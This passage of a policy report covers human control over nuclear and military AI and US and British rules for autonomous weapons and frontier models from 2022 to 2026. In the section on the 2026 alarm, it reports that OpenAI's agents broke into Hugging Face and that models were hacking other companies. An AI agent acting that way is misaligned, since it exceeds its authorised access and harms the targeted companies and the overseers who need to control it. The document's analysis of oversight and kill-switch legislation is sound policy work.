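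If the president orders a launch, a person has made the decision, so the government has kept its pledge. The pledge rules out a system that launches by itself, which gives the president a chance to refuse, and that matters a lot. But it doesn't give the president more time to decide, require a second set of sensors that works without the same software, or require anyone to tell the president how often such alarms are false.

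The best-known real case supporting this concern is from September 1983, when Soviet computers reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the satellites' error. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His judgement mattered at the early-warning stage, which a pledge about the launch decision does not cover.

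### The pledges, from 2022 to 2024

Britain's defence ministry promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. That summer the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon repeated much of this promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October.

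The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and planning advice. In the false alarm above, a person would have to take part in assessing the missiles as well as in ordering the response. But each government decides which actions are "critical", and "involvement" might mean little more than a person watching a screen.

In its first draft of the Political Declaration on military AI, the United States asked other states to make nearly the same promise. The final version of November 2023 left out this nuclear commitment, so the governments that endorsed the declaration did not take it on.

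China followed on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary included the same point. The leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

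This wording is narrower than the 2022 paper's because it covers only the launch decision. It does not define human control, set a deadline or provide a way to check compliance. It was still the two countries' first such statement. Their only formal talks on AI, held in Geneva that May, are not thought to have covered nuclear decisions.

### What Congress proposed and what it enacted

In April 2023 Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and three House members, one of them a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the government from spending money to have an autonomous system launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for a launch, without meaningful human control. The bill defined meaningful human control as control over the choice and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use.

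A ban on spending would have been binding, since officials may not spend federal money on something Congress has forbidden. But neither chamber voted on the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025.

Congress did enact a softer clause in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Section 1638 makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists include checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

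The clause therefore covers communications as well as the launch itself. But although the law is binding, the clause is only a statement of policy. It contains no ban, funding condition or penalty, and creates almost no duty that a court could enforce. It would also do little to prevent a launch in response to the false alarm, because officers carrying out the president's mistaken order would still be taking positive action.

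### The General Assembly's resolution on nuclear AI

On 6 November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly later adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also encourages states to study the dangers together and asks nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep people in ultimate control, but none of this is legally binding.

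Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, did not vote against it.

Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control of nuclear weapons, so their votes do not show that they want machines to launch them. The three jointly explained their position in the committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Klare ties the American vote to President Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI. That aim cannot fully explain all three votes, because Britain and France did not oppose the broader resolution on military AI that the United States voted against on the same day.

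The scope of the text is a more likely reason. It covers entire command systems, as the table shows.

| Task | US and Chinese leaders, 2024 | US, British and French paper, 2022 | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Not covered | Covered if "critical" to informing a decision | Probably covered, as part of the command system |
| Communications | Not covered | Covered if "critical" to informing or executing a decision | Covered |
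| Planning advice | Not covered | Covered if "critical" to informing a decision | Probably covered, as part of the command system |
| Order to launch | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A nuclear state might accept the launch rule but object to other countries telling it how to run its radars and radio networks. It might also dislike the link to abolishing nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers usually resist in UN texts. Neither objection is frivolous, but if scope was their only concern, the opponents could have tried to write a narrower text.

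Efforts to build on the resolution in 2026 have not brought the nuclear states closer to agreement. Guterres told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in April that humanity must never cede control over nuclear weapons, according to RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026). Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reported that the conference ended in May without consensus.

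On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright urged nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned about AI in early-warning, command and communications systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, so the warning came only from countries without nuclear weapons.

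### The US and Chinese dialogue of 2026

Economic officials began the latest talks between Washington and Beijing. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the AI discussions were part of trade consultations.

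Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that month. Both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, with the next exchange due by November. Their statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons or armed forces in describing the dialogue or the channel.

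For military crises, the two sides agreed to sign a separate memorandum on communication between their armed forces, but China's account gave few details, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It is not obvious which of the two arrangements officials would use if an AI agent broke into a military network.

Experts have drawn the connection between AI and nuclear weapons that the governments left out. Shortly before the summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals that grew out of a long-running unofficial dialogue. According to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, their main concern is that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the targeted government minutes to decide whether the other government had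 ordered an attack.

Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack the systems that command them. He also wanted a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government had endorsed the proposals.

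#### The November statements

Bessent went further on 20 November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He said both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This was the first time the 2026 talks had linked AI to military use, and a nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation.

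The Chinese account is much vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quoted no agreement on military operations, only Xi's call to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. He said in the same interview that people should take part in "any" military decision AI makes, which would rule out a ship's automatic gun, but then limited the ban on autonomy to "major" actions.

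On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin had a chance to put a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons in writing when they issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) goes through the text almost line by line, and the passages on nuclear weapons do not mention AI. The three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Trump did say he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

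### Do pledges that nobody can check reduce the risk?

A pledge to keep the launch decision with people is unlikely to be verified in the way older arms treaties were. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see what software a president's advisers use. A government could prove that it had kept its pledge only by opening its most secret computers to a rival, and it could change the software after the inspectors left. The dispute is therefore about whether a pledge is worth having without verification.

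The Mint commentary makes the most detailed case that the 2024 statement mattered. Diplomats needed more than a year to negotiate one sentence. China tends to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so Beijing had to distance itself somewhat from Moscow to agree. On this view, the statement showed that the two rivals could manage a shared danger while they competed.

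That is good evidence that China took the wording seriously, but weaker evidence that it made anyone safer. Leaders rarely want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so they may have promised only what they would have done anyway. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the pledge an important point of agreement, but also found signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The pledge doesn't rule this out, because it allows nearly everything short of the launch decision.

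Croucher gives a reason to be more sceptical. The five permanent members of the Security Council declared in January 2022 that nuclear war must never be fought, and 52 days later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. Russia has not broken the letter of the declaration, since it has not used a nuclear weapon, but the declaration evidently did not stop it from making nuclear threats. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the Shenzhen version but added, "We need much more than rhetoric."

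Lonergan more usefully judges the US and Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. They don't limit what either side may build, and the September plans have no means of enforcement. A pledge could still help rivals understand each other if officials used it to ask specific questions, such as how many independent sensors must confirm an attack before anyone advises a president to launch. Without such questions, the pledge may falsely reassure leaders about a rival whose early-warning software they know nothing about.

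The incident channel should be easier to judge than the pledge, because an incident can become public, and people can then check whether a government gave warning. The channel also depends on governments hearing about incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then agree on which ones to share. Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. In July OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so Washington could not have warned anyone during that week.

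## National rules for military AI in the United States and Britain

International pledges on military AI do little until each government turns them into orders for its own forces. In the United States and Britain, those orders are mostly rules that the defence ministry writes and can change without a vote. In 2026, congressional committees drafted a bill that would turn part of the American rules into law.

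### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development begins and again before troops use them, but it does not ban any weapon.

Three officials make each decision. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence policy law.

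Many weapons with some autonomy never go through this review. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons, such as "fire and forget" missiles
- supervised systems that defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone against sudden attack, if they fire only at objects
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

Suppose a company offers an armed drone that patrols a valley for six hours and attacks any vehicle matching a stored description. None of the exemptions applies. Before development, the officials would ask whether commanders could exercise appropriate judgement over the drone, and whether it would stop or request instructions when it reached the time and area limits its commander had set. They would also look at the designers' plans for preventing failures, tampering and hacking. Before deployment, they would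 want trained operators, controls those operators can understand, results from realistic tests, and a legal review.

In cases of "urgent military need", the officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive these requirements, apart from the legal review.

A directive is an order from the department's leaders to everyone below them. An official who fields a weapon without the required approval can be disciplined for disobeying it. But the directive gives outsiders no right to sue, and the leaders can amend or cancel it at any time. A deputy secretary signed the 2023 version, and the same office grants exceptions to it.

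Congress has responded mainly by demanding information. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. The 2026 act also requires written, unclassified notice within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason and the expected duration. Congress may therefore learn of a waiver only after the weapon is in use.

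### The call for an update

Sen. Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chaired a Senate armed services subcommittee, told Emil Michael at a hearing on 19 May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating". According to The Cipher Brief, he cited what adversaries can now do and what the military had learned in Iran. He also expected the policy to change more often than in the past, because different autonomous weapons carry different levels of risk.

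Ernst and Michael may have wanted different updates. Ernst asked whether oversight was keeping pace with the weapons, while Michael gave examples of weapons he wanted, including autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Neither specified whether an update should tighten the checks or speed up the approvals.

*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favoured a limited revision, on the grounds that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 version still appeared to be in force in early December.

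The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems for all the armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January for proposing a commander to President Trump and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operations. Congress must authorise the command, according to Vincent, but if it does not, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

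### From $225 million to $55 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. It grew out of Replicator, a Biden-era programme that the Pentagon dissolved in 2025 after technical and purchasing problems, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The group's budget was $225 million in fiscal year 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration asked for about $55 billion, roughly 240 times as much.

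Almost all of the increase depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Only $1 billion was in the ordinary budget.

| Money for the group | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225 million | Enacted; a stopgap law continues funding at 2026 levels until 11 December |
| Ordinary request for 2027 | $1 billion | House appropriators approved it; not enacted |
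| Reconciliation request for 2027 | $53.6 billion | Not enacted |
| Senate appropriators' addition for 2027 | $3 billion | In a committee's bill; not enacted |

So none of the increase had become law. The stopgap also bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates above 2026 levels, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so the Pentagon could not begin the expansion before the funding was approved.

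The reconciliation request was in trouble well before the November elections. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, but the budget plan the House adopted in July allowed its armed services committee to add at most $60 billion to the deficit. The drone request alone would have used up almost 90% of that $60 billion. The Senate had not adopted a plan. By early December reconciliation appeared to have reached "a dead end", according to a headline on the same page as Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote*, though Trump still insisted that nobody could cut his defence request.

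The objections were mostly about the method of funding. Defense One (2026) reported that Sen. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, worried that repeated use of reconciliation for defence would weaken the committees that normally decide spending. Senate appropriators, then led by Republicans, wanted steady annual funding for drones and other priorities. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* said progress would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". The appropriators' extra $3 billion, reported in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, is a small fraction of the request but more than 13 times the group's 2026 budget.

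The choice of a reconciliation bill for the $53.6 billion also matters for oversight. Ordinary spending bills often carry conditions, but Senate rules keep provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget out of reconciliation bills, so it would have been hard to attach a rule about human judgement to the money.

### What the two defence bills contain

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defence policy each year and authorises spending, but separate appropriations acts provide the money. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June by 18 votes to 9. This was the first time the committee had tried to regulate military AI in this way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

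The committee took most of its AI text from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware. The Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the aim was to regulate autonomous weapons without discouraging them.

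The House version has fewer limits. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update of policy on AI and autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House generally favoured industry and innovation, while the Senate was sometimes more rigid.

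| Provision | Bill | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Senate | Prohibits |
| No AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Senate | Prohibits |
| No use of the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States | Senate | Prohibits |
| Human supervision, a way to stop the system, manual control if it fails, and records of how it selected targets | Senate | Conditions use |
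| Senior review and realistic testing | Senate | Conditions use |
| Repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Senate | Requires reporting |
| Programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | House | Requires reporting and repair |
| Update of policy on AI and autonomous systems | House | Asks for a policy |
| Contract rules to keep companies from training commercial models on government data | House | Conditions contracts |
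| Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command | Senate | Permits a new command |
| Department-wide system for deploying AI agents | Senate | Requires wider use |

The first prohibition is weaker than it looks because it repeats the directive's vague phrase. The conditions are more specific. An inspector can check whether an operator can stop a drone and whether there is a record of why it attacked a particular lorry.

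The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's independent testing office check that weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. If Congress imposed the duty without restoring the money, the tests might be late or superficial.

The surveillance clause resembles one of the two limits Anthropic refused to drop from its Pentagon contract. The Arms Control Association found the clause less specific than protections in rival Democratic bills.

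The two reporting schemes overlap and resemble the way airlines learn from near misses. If software mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle in an exercise and the operator stops it, nobody is hurt, but other units using the same software need to know about the error. The House programme would cover AI across the department, including systems still being developed or purchased, according to MeriTalk.

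#### Proposals left out

Several Democrats had introduced stricter or more detailed bills that June. Sen. Adam Schiff of California proposed design and safety requirements in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. Sen. Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed rules on human judgement in *S. 4682*. The committee adopted substantial parts of a bill Kelly had written with Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, but did not take up a proposal by Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch.

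Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a House amendment to remove a programme for joint American and Israeli work on defence technology. Most Democrats joined Republicans in defeating it, MeriTalk reported. The vote is poor evidence of members' views on AI limits, because the programme covers defence technology generally and the amendment also concerned relations with Israel.

### A bill without a final text

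On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the committee's version of the NDAA when a motion to begin got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212.

Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most House Democrats voted no because of the war with Iran, and that Rep. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said supporting anything on defence meant "de facto supporting this war". Senate Democrats, who were holding up the bill, gave the same reason and also objected to the size of the budget. The bill's AI rules came mainly from Democrats and had little to do with the party's opposition.

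Committee staff have since been negotiating a compromise, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported in late November that work on the text continued. Kaine expected Congress to settle the NDAA and defence spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That would tie the AI rules to a much larger dispute about money. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that negotiators were discussing another stopgap funding bill lasting into late March, and that Democrats wanted it to restrict offensive operations against Iran.

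In early December the AI provisions were still proposals. If Congress does not enact a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions will lapse. The new Democratic majorities would then start again, probably with Reed, who helped write the Senate's AI text, as chairman of the Senate armed services committee. A delay might produce stricter rules, but Democrats will have fewer than the 60 senators they need to end debate without Republican help, and Trump could veto the bill.

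The Senate bill would permit the new command, but *Defense Daily* described support for the command in the NDAA negotiations as tenuous, so Hegseth may have to use the memo's fallback plan.

### Should the limits be in a statute?

The main argument for a statute is that it would be harder to undo than a department policy, since repeal requires both chambers of Congress and normally the president. Michael's prediction of more frequent policy changes strengthens this argument, because Congress would often be reacting to a new policy after the department had adopted it. A statute would also bind the deputy secretary, who now grants waivers, unless Congress let him waive it too.

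Supporters can also point to evidence that Pentagon projects do not always follow its softer rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials responsible for ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. It compared their answers with six principles for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

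The division that teaches staff about these principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review.

These findings show that guidance can easily go unfollowed when it lacks binding force or the staff to carry it out. They are weaker evidence about Directive 3000.09, which carries more authority than a memo. The GAO looked at ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. A statute would not fill the seven empty posts unless Congress also funded them.

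#### The Pentagon's reply

Michael argued that policy must keep up with the threat and the technology. This is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards into law. A limit on error rates that looks strict in 2026 could be lax two years later, or could rule out a weapon safer than the one it would replace. But Congress can specify who must approve a weapon, or require that someone be able to stop it, without predicting how the software will work.

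Hegseth's objection goes further. His AI strategy memo of January 2026 told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues quote it. Alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. If he is right, each extra approval creates a disadvantage in war that its supporters tend to overlook. However, a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicles is also a military failure, and commanders may stop using systems they do not trust. The directive already has a waiver for emergencies, and Congress could keep one.

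#### Sceptics in Congress

Some legislators prefer to ask for policies and reports. The House bill does this, and its sponsors can argue that the department knows more about weapons than Congress does. At the April roundtable, Rep. John McGuire worried that software could keep soldiers from acting, which is a more direct objection to new limits.

Requiring reports from the Pentagon has its own problems. Last year's National Defense Authorization Act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026 to prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. By the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that it existed. The committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and its report is due on 31 January 2027. The act also required a common method for assessing the department's AI models, but the first assessments of major systems are not due until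 January 2028, when the models will probably be out of date. Both chambers' 2027 bills would abolish dozens of older reporting requirements, which suggests that members know many of the reports they request go unread.

A statute is worth having to set a few lasting requirements, such as senior approval, a way to stop the weapon and a record of each attack. It would do less to settle the meaning of "appropriate", which the Senate text leaves to the Pentagon. Even if the statute were clear, Congress would have to do most of the enforcement, through hearings and control of funding, because courts rarely review how the armed forces choose their weapons.

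### Britain: *Proceed with Caution*

Britain also relies on departmental rules, but Parliament does not pass an annual defence policy law that could change them. A special committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapons. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, published on 1 December that year, the committee concluded that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible".

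A Lords committee cannot force the government to act on its recommendations, but ministers are expected to reply to them, and did so in February 2024. The table tracks the report's main recommendations up to the end of 2026.

| Recommendation | Government's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons | Refused | No known national definition, though Britain joined the consensus on a working description at Geneva in September 2026 |
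| Ensure human control throughout a weapon's life | Agreed in substance, but preferred "context-appropriate human involvement" | New departmental rules in November 2024 |
| Work faster towards an effective international instrument | Supported talks but considered existing law sufficient | Talks until 2028, with Britain reportedly against a binding law |
| Seek a ban on AI in nuclear command systems | Repeated its promise of human political control | No ban |
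| Improve the buying of AI and software | Pointed to reforms under way | New procurement arrangements, but MPs still saw a gap between rhetoric and reality in January 2025 |
| Give Parliament the information and time to scrutinise policy | Agreed in general terms | A Lords debate in April 2024 and published rules, but no statute |

The government made the most progress on recommendations it could carry out through its own procedures, and the least on those that might have limited its choice of weapons. Some of the changes may have happened anyway, since the defence ministry was already writing new AI rules when the committee reported.

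The British government's refusal to define autonomous weapons was the clearest disagreement. Ministers feared that a definition would help campaigners who wanted to ban some of these weapons. That is a weak reason, because the Pentagon has had a definition since 2012 and the United States has still resisted a binding treaty. Without a definition, Parliament cannot easily test the government's assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, because that assurance depends on what "fully" means.

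#### The British rules in force

Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the defence ministry published in November 2024. It turns five principles from a 2022 policy into instructions for staff, covering the effect on people, human responsibility, understanding of the system, bias and harm, and reliability. Each main part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks from the start and refer serious ones to more senior staff. Britain also reviews the legality of new weapons but does not normally publish the results.

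Like the Pentagon's directive, the publication binds people inside the ministry, which can revise it without asking Parliament. But it covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. The difference matters for software such as the "digital targeting web", a network linking sensors to weapons that Britain's 2025 defence review called for by 2027. The publication applies to a program that recommends targets to a British officer, while Directive 3000.09 would not require a senior review of the same program in the United States.

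## From warnings to bills in Washington, 2023 to 2026

The defence bills cover how armed forces use AI. Congress has also considered rules for the companies that build frontier models, during two waves of alarm. The first began in 2023 and led to closed forums, a roadmap and several bills that lapsed. The second, in the summer and autumn of 2026, led to proposals for compulsory testing, outside audits, shutdown mechanisms and a ban on superintelligence. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

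### Forums, a roadmap and a revoked order

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. The subcommittee's leaders, Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Sen. Josh Hawley, put licensing into a joint framework for legislation that September.

Executives continued to play a large part in framing the problem. Sen. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked his guests whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, and they all raised their hands. It was easy to agree because Schumer didn't specify what the government would do. Hawley complained that senators were taking private advice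 from companies they might have to regulate.

In July 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified alongside Dario Amodei, who warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. The most detailed Senate proposal of the period was a framework on CBRN and cyber threats, which Sens. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published in April 2024. It would have required developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, and reviewers would have assessed only the safeguards against those threats.

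Schumer's bipartisan working group issued its own roadmap a month later. It recommended at least $32 billion of federal spending to develop AI and put safeguards around it, according to the AP, and left it to Senate committees to write any safety rules. Romney's group turned its framework into a bill in December 2024, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired. A milder bill by Sens. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in the summer of 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

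President Biden could act faster than Congress because an executive order needs no vote. His order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and the results of their safety tests, to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty, and three days later he told officials to identify measures taken under it that they should suspend or rescind. The government kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the center went on testing models with the companies' agreement.

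Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, summed up the result in November 2026. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said.

### The alarm of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July gave members of Congress an event to cite. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it potentially the first in a series of escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told a television interviewer on 6 August that Congress had to pass his bill within the year because advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

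Sponsors had done most of the drafting of these bills before the break-in became public. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill in September 2025. In June 2026 a bipartisan group of House members released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which already included independent auditors for large developers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in late June. He also wrote the kill switch bill with Lieu, and the sponsor's copy of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The break-in drew attention to these bills and strengthened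 the case for them.

Two proposals followed the summer's incidents. On 3 September Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek one. In March he had proposed halting data centre construction until Congress legislated on AI's dangers, in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Also on 3 September, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a bill on AI agents.

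Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came days later. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging a slower pace of development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Trump replied on 14 September by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that might drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

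### What the bills would require

The table covers the five main bills on frontier AI and agents. Four are from 2026. The fifth is Hawley and Blumenthal's bill from 2025, and they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it in September 2026.

| Bill and sponsors | Duty | Trigger | Penalty | Furthest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Take part in Energy Department testing before release; hand over code, training data and model weights on request | Training with more than 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, 29 September 2025 |
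| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan) | Publish reports on models and report incidents; larger developers also publish safety frameworks and undergo audits | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies that earn and spend more | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Referred to two House committees, 23 July 2026 |
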